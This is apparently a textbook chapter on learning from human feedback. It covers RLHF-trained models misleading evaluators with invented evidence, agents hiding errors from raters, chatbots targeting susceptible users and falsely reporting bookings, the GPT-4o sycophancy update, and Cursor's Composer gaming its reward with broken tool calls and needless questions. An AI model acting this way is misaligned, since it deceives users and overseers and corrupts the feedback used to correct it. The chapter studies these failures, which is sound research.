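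The evaluators then judged model outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
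| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence they invented afterward was more convincing and included official-sounding statistics. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed its error, while after RLHF it argued consistently for its wrong answer. Programs became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was written clearly enough for evaluators to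 find the error.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds against 540, so they weren't putting in less effort. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less, so flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused most of the effect. The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

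### What a rerun found

The reading results now look much less general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the passages to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't check it, and a persuasive guess was about the best the policy could do. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code themselves, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

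Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with three changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at around 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of learned reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so that pattern also depended on the choice of model or on how the researchers prompted it.

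Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges can't check everything either. This is a reasonable defense of limiting the reward model's information, since a rater in a hurry may well skip a long passage. It's a weaker defense of shortening the policy's text, because a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to withhold the passage from the model answering the questions.

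The rerun didn't include human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers would be. The original finding still stands that people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had the passage in front of them. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF would produce a model like that.

Nobody has rerun the programming experiment, which is the main reason its result has held up somewhat better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The reward was also only a stand-in for human judgment. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators, but it was a fixed rule and couldn't adapt. A person who had been fooled by a few programs might start writing harder tests,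 and a model trained on that person's judgments would then have to pass them.

Wen and colleagues also didn't test whether a longer time limit, such as six or thirty minutes, would have undone the effect. People can answer the reading questions correctly if they have long enough, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But those people weren't reading arguments from a model trained to persuade.

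A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested models of about the same size (7 and 8 billion parameters) in more scenarios (3,600). In each scenario, a user asked a model acting as a shopping assistant about a feature of a product, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The model had information that the product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

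| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the product. These shifted less than its claims did, so the model had mainly become less likely to report the facts, rather than confused about them. The effect is very large, but in this setting good news pleases the customer, who can't check it. A rater who could look up the product would presumably reward honest answers more often.

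### When raters see only part of what happened

Software agents often do work that nobody watches. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what happens to RLHF when raters have to guess at the part they didn't see. Their argument splits a policy's average approval into three terms:

approved = wanted + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is how much the rater overrates the policy's work on average, counting only the times they think it went better than it did. The underestimate is the average amount they underrate it, counting only the times they think it went worse than it did.

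Suppose RLHF selects policy R, but policy B is actually better. R then has higher approval than B despite being worth less, so raters must overestimate R more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the second problem overjustification, where the policy gives up some real value to make sure that the rater doesn't underrate it.

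In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install software, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a hidden failure leaves nothing in the log, just as if the agent had never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 3 points, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −3, and no attempt 0, and that installation works half the time. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.

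If the rater thinks there's a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they value it at −0.3 points. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.35 points, more than the 1 point for installing openly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above one in three.

More suspicious raters can cause overjustification, where the agent gives people more proof than they need because the rater doesn't trust it. Suppose another installation always works and normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to print a long log that proves it worked. The result is worth 3 points, minus half a point for the nuisance if the agent prints the log. A rater who sees no message and thinks there's a 20% chance that the agent skipped the job values the result at 2.4 points. Printing the log earns 2.5, so the agent learns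 to print it. A chatbot that explains every step of an easy sum may be doing something similar.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula given what they believe, and that there are unlimited comparisons. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons. The one exception, which is unrealistic, is a rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, and so could judge it correctly without looking at the log.

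A developer who knows what raters can't see could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations by building the rater's beliefs into the reward model. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so even unlimited comparisons couldn't show how much the rater objected to the suppression. The method also needs an accurate model of what each rater believes on seeing each log, which is much harder to get for a real person than for a simulated one. When the log does contain enough information, small errors in this belief model cause only small errors in the reward.

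### When more raters, time, tools or expertise help

Adding raters improves accuracy if their mistakes are independent and each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. In the Great Wall example, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the *wrong* answer, so a panel of 101 would be wrong about 98% of the time.

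Adding raters also doesn't help when people have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people may have no real opinion about many routine answers, such as a standard greeting. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings, identical content received scores across the whole scale. Some of this variation could come from people using the scale differently, but asking the same person twice would show which ratings are stable. If a rater's answers change at random, a developer should probably leave that comparison out instead of paying for more opinions on it.

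More time helps if the rater could find the mistake but hasn't yet. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters might have caught some of the invented evidence if they had spent longer on the passage. But rewatching the clip of the robot hand would not have shown people how far the gripper was from the object. More time also doesn't help when an agent hides its errors, because even a careful reader would find no sign of them in the log.

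In these cases, raters need better tools, or at least a better view. For the robot, a second camera would have worked as well as white lines did. For the software agent, the developer could record errors in a separate log that the agent can't suppress. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easy judgments based on partial information with a few laborious ones where the rater sees everything. A tool helps only if it reveals the difference between good and bad work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run any tests they liked, but they wrote only a few, and wrong programs could pass them. Researchers have tried to address this with critique models and debate, in which AI systems help people find mistakes.

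Experts help most when they know something the other raters don't and agree with each other on what a good answer is. Almost any astronomer would correct the claim about the Great Wall. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists used shared instructions and detailed criteria to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental health questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality of the answers they were judging. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

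The three psychiatrists agreed most about answers on ADHD and least about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage. Their average scores on a five-point scale differed by as much as 1.69 points. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that erases each expert's approach. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common these disagreements are in the profession. The psychiatrists also saw isolated answers without a patient's history, and they might have agreed more with fuller information.

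Replacing crowdworkers with experts can therefore remove factual errors and still leave developers to choose between reasonable approaches. Disagreement among experts also makes progress harder to measure. The study included responses to people who had delusions or felt hopeless, and agreeing with such users can be dangerous. If one psychiatrist thinks a new model challenges them too little and another thinks it challenges them too much, the developer's conclusion about whether the model has improved will depend on which psychiatrist it asks.

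## Learning from users and operators while the system is in use

Users know what they wanted from an AI system and often find out soon afterward whether its answer worked, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Users also give their feedback for free. Software companies now train models on what users click, keep and complain about, and robotics companies train models on the moments when an operator takes over the controls.

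### How a reaction becomes a reward

The simplest reaction is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The standard RLHF recipe can't use it directly, because that recipe needs comparisons between answers and the user has usually seen only one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO, a method that needs only a set of answers people liked and a set they didn't.

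Users also give feedback through ordinary use of a product, without clicking a feedback button. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it when the model's confidence is high enough. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers were interrupted less but accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

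Acceptance rates can mislead too. GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

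| | Paid ratings | Reactions in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tens of thousands of judgments for InstructGPT | Up to hundreds of millions of requests a day |
| Task | Usually somebody else's | The user's own |
| Who responds | People the developer selected and instructed | Whoever bothers to react |
| When | After reading the answer, often against written criteria | Often within seconds, before the consequences |
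| What the model knows about the judge | Usually nothing | Whatever the user has revealed |

Paid raters don't live with the consequences of an answer either, but they have less reason than users to favor flattering answers, such as praise for a user's business plan. User feedback is also self-selected. The people who press a feedback button may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and those who have stopped using the product leave no feedback.

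The last row of the table matters most for manipulation. A model with no information about its rater can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages can reveal their opinions, mood and weaknesses, so Williams and colleagues argue that training on user feedback can produce tricks tailored to the individual.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

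On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

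A small change in the weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, then

lead of the frank answer = (1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The frank answer leads by 0.1 points at w = 0.3 and trails by 0.2 at w = 0.4. With even starting odds and a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.1, a fully optimized chatbot would give the frank answer 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

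Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly repeated the reward the update had added. A model that had learned to please users in the short term should do well on these measures.

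Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said that this model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, though the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

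By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates:

- Problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
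- Tests for sycophancy became part of the release process, and the company promised broader offline evaluations, better A/B tests and closer checks against its published principles for model behavior.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and would let users choose among several personalities. It kept user feedback as a source of training data. Most of the changes give people more power to overrule a favorable metric. This is sensible because the testers' vague unease was the best warning the company had.

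### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, does most of its learning in simulated coding environments. It is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so the company also trains Composer on how real programmers respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in 2026:

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
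2. Software converts their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so programmers may use several versions of Composer in a day. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update. Training on reactions to older versions would increase the risk of overoptimization. Each update needs so many reactions because individual ones are very noisy.

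In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Small gains could add up with several updates a day. But the post doesn't report the starting levels or how many cycles produced these gains, so it's hard to judge how much a programmer would notice.

The loop also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in the right format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose that success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A task with a 30% chance of success is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because the example is discarded. Training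 would favor breaking the call whenever the chance of success was below half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, since a programmer's request may be ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

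### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users have work to do and will complain, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

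The GPT-4o case shows how much depends on that "if". Users in the A/B test liked the update. The problem became clear quickly, within about three days of the start of the release, but the update had already gone out to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's staff had to decide that a popular model was behaving badly. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down data of the same kind might have pushed the model further in the wrong direction.

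Users can expose cheating only if they notice it and dislike it. Programmers can often do both, because bad code tends to fail when they run it, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job, they may be grateful for months. Even in programming, an edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in the code and count as a success.

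Cursor's examples only modestly support the argument. The company's monitoring caught the needless questions, and the post doesn't mention complaints about them. Staff can also catch odd behavior in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. The team noticed this during simulated training and responds to such habits by adding extra rewards. Live use probably exposes annoying failures sooner than a simulation would, but it offers little protection against failures that people enjoy.

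### Training on the approval of susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the results.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence. In another setting, a booking assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant learned, also within a few rounds, to say that it had made the booking.

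Realistically, not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without that hint.

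Feedback from the 98% of users who prefer good advice doesn't stop a chatbot from learning to encourage the susceptible 2%, because a model can learn a different answer for each kind of prompt. Suppose every user gives 1 point to the answer they prefer and −1 to the other. A chatbot that always gives good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 1.00. The average gain is only 0.04 points, but it is 2 points in each conversation with a susceptible user, and those are the conversations where training changes the chatbot's behavior. A smaller share of susceptible users makes such conversations rarer, which may slow the learning, but encouragement still scores higher in them.

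The problem is also hard to detect when few users are susceptible. With 2% of users susceptible, the therapy model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

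Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also learned harmful behavior. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected harmful answers to win approval. The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit susceptible users, but they do not measure how many such users exist or how often those users would reward harm.

Later evidence supports the general concern more than the specific finding about targeting. The GPT-4o update showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can help push a widely used chatbot toward agreeing with people and even validating harmful impulses. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant for immediate satisfaction, and it learned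 to promise features that products didn't have. Neither case tested whether a model treats susceptible people differently from others.

### Why imitation is not enough for robots

A robot's operator can give much more specific feedback than a thumbs-down by taking the controls and showing the robot what to do. These corrections are especially valuable because demonstrations alone seldom show how to recover from mistakes. A person demonstrating driving rarely leaves the lane, so a program that imitates them sees few examples of getting back. One small steering error puts the program in an unfamiliar position, where it is more likely to make another. *π∗0.6* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops models for robots, gives these compounding errors as the reason it's easy to get a robot to succeed half of the time and very hard to get it to succeed every time.

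Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the program disagrees with the expert a fraction ε of the time in situations that the expert gets into. Then

program's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it can spoil up to T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 spoiled steps, which guarantees nothing because an attempt has only 100 steps.

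The bound is a worst case, but a bad real case is not far from it. If a program is right 99% of the time on the expert's path but never recovers from its first mistake, it would spend an average of about 37 steps of a 100-step task off that path (the sum of 1 − 0.99<sup>t</sup> for t from 1 to 100).

### Learning from the system's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

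1. Train a policy to imitate the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

The program now learns how to return to the lane, because the data includes the times it left. Suppose that ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. Then

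policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

We can prove this by starting with the expert in control for the whole task and handing over one more step at a time to the policy. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, and these amounts sum to uTε.

| Case, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Imitation only (T²ε) | 100 |
| Own mistakes, u = 1 | 1 |
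| Own mistakes, u = 5 | 5 |
| Own mistakes, no recovery possible (u = 100) | 100 |

The improvement therefore depends on whether the expert can recover quickly. If a robot drops a glass, no later action will help, and the guarantee is no better than before. The table also makes DAgger look better than it is by using the same ε throughout, because being right 99% of the time is harder in the messy situations a beginner gets into than on an expert's path.

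DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant to uTε. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, unlimited data in each round, and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have. In practice, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

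Labeling every moment of a robot's movement would be tedious for a person. In HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, the person watches and takes over when the robot does badly, and their actions during the takeover become training data. The operator is on the loop, and each intervention both prevents a failure and teaches the robot.

### How much corrections help real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. For each task, an operator usually gave 20 to 30 demonstrations, plus about five minutes of examples of success and failure to train a classifier to recognize success. The robot then practiced with the classifier's output as its reward, while the operator corrected it with a 3D mouse. Corrections were frequent at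 first and declined toward zero as the robot improved.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections but has no reward. Both received a similar amount of human input.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
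| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The success rates come from 100 trials per task, so a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The training time includes the robot's own movements, pauses and computing, with a person supervising, so it is an upper limit on how long the operator controlled the robot during training.

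HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitating policies. A policy that only copies corrections also copies the operator's hesitations. If the robot is also rewarded for success, the corrections can show it where to look for a solution, and it can then practice and improve on what the person did.

When the researchers replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, so that task didn't need corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks.

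If operators repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task, the learning program comes to overrate the situations before the takeover, and training can become unstable. Luo and colleagues recommend making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. Their system soon became a standard for comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method tested against it on five real tasks, still starts with 20 demonstrations and has a person correct the robot with a 3D mouse.

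HIL-SERL trains a small policy for one task at a time. In 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a related approach to a much larger general-purpose model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model, π∗0.6, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how it learned from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. A second model estimated how far each attempt was from success, and these estimates determined which actions to label as good or bad, except that corrections always counted as good.

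Robots trained on their own experience, with corrections, completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as robots trained on demonstrations alone, with roughly half the failure rate. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The paper reports human help in episodes instead of hours. Espresso making used 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without, and box assembly used 360 with corrections and 600 without in each of two rounds. If each corrected episode had run to the task's time limit (200 seconds for espresso and 600 for a box), an operator would have supervised about 24 hours of espresso making and 120 hours of box assembly. This rough estimate leaves out the work of resetting the equipment and judging whether each attempt succeeded.

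Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts don't correct consistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities like speed. The robot became nearly as fast as its human teachers at folding T-shirts and shorts, which made it hard to correct. The team used only the robot's own attempts for that task, 300 in each of two rounds, and the number of items it folded per hour still rose by about 50%. People still judged which attempts had succeeded.

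In commercial use, operators' interventions can both serve customers and supply training data. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes Ultra's robots, which pack online orders in warehouses. When a robot gets stuck, a remote team steps in, and its actions become training data for the next version of the model. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour day. At Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots in San Francisco, adding the company's own data to the model's early training halved interventions per load. But fewer interventions also mean fewer corrections to learn from, and the robot learns nothing from mistakes that the remote team doesn't notice.

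## Training with less human judgment

Human judgments are slow and expensive, and some outputs are too long or too difficult for raters to check at all. Developers need fewer judgments if they have another model help or replace the rater, or if they train on tasks where a program can check the result. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do it earlier, by writing a principle or a test that is then applied to every answer in training.

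### Feedback from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to rate how harmful its answers were. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, even to people with bad intentions, and wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, the model produces its own demonstrations:

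1. The model gets a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbor's wifi, and answers it.
2. The software picks a principle at random and asks the model what is wrong with the answer. The model might reply that using someone's wifi without permission invades their privacy.
3. The software asks the model to rewrite the answer to fix the problem.
4. After several rounds of this, the developer trains a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

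The second stage replaces the human comparisons with those of a feedback model. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and the feedback model chooses the one that better fits a given principle. The feedback model's probabilities for the two choices become the label. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Unlike a single rater's vote, such a label can reflect uncertainty, but it can also be far too confident. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label means the two scores differ by 4.6 points, and a 60% label means they differ by 0.4. At λ = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 10²⁰ for the 99% label and by 58 for the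 60% label.

People rated the finished models less harmful than models trained with human feedback on harm. The finished models were also less evasive, and tended to explain their objections instead of just refusing. But AI feedback didn't prevent overoptimization. When Anthropic trained models for too long, they began adding the same comforting phrases to most of their answers to harmful requests.

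Human judgment remained in several places. Anthropic's researchers wrote the 16 principles for each stage, people wrote about 42,000 of the 183,000 harmful prompts, and human raters supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The principles also leave much to interpretation. If a principle says to choose the less harmful answer, the feedback model has to apply the idea of harm it learned in training. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes the trade-off as better scalability in exchange for possible bias or drift from what people intended.

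Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one policy on each kind of label and had people judge the results.

| What people judged | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the base model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the base model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (base model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

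In the main experiments, the model that supplied the labels was much larger than the policy, so part of the result may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. When the labeling model was the same size as the policy, people still preferred the new summaries to the base model's 68% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for tasks that ordinary raters can judge. It can't show what happens on tasks too hard for them, because ordinary raters also judged the results.

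### Critics that help the rater

A critique model points out possible flaws before a person makes the decision. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They needed code with known errors, so they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then trained the critic with RLHF, in which people compared critiques partly by whether they caught the inserted bug.

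People preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. The critic model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, though most of those tasks were not coding tasks.

The critic's main weakness was that it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 80 of those but also 180 (20%) of the 900 sound ones. A rater who trusts every flag will then reject more good programs than bad ones. In OpenAI's experiment, contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. With the critic's help, raters could check specific complaints, which is usually easier than searching a program for anything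 that might be wrong.

People still have to decide which flaws matter. A critic trained on inserted bugs may miss kinds of error that its trainers didn't think to insert.

### Debate

A persuasive model can mislead a person, as happened to the evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue for different answers and rewarding the one that a judge picks as the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one model invents a quotation, the other gains by pointing that out, so the judge only has to settle the disputed point rather than the whole question.

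Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater argued for each. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The accuracy of language model judges rose from 48% to 76%. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when one model argued unopposed.

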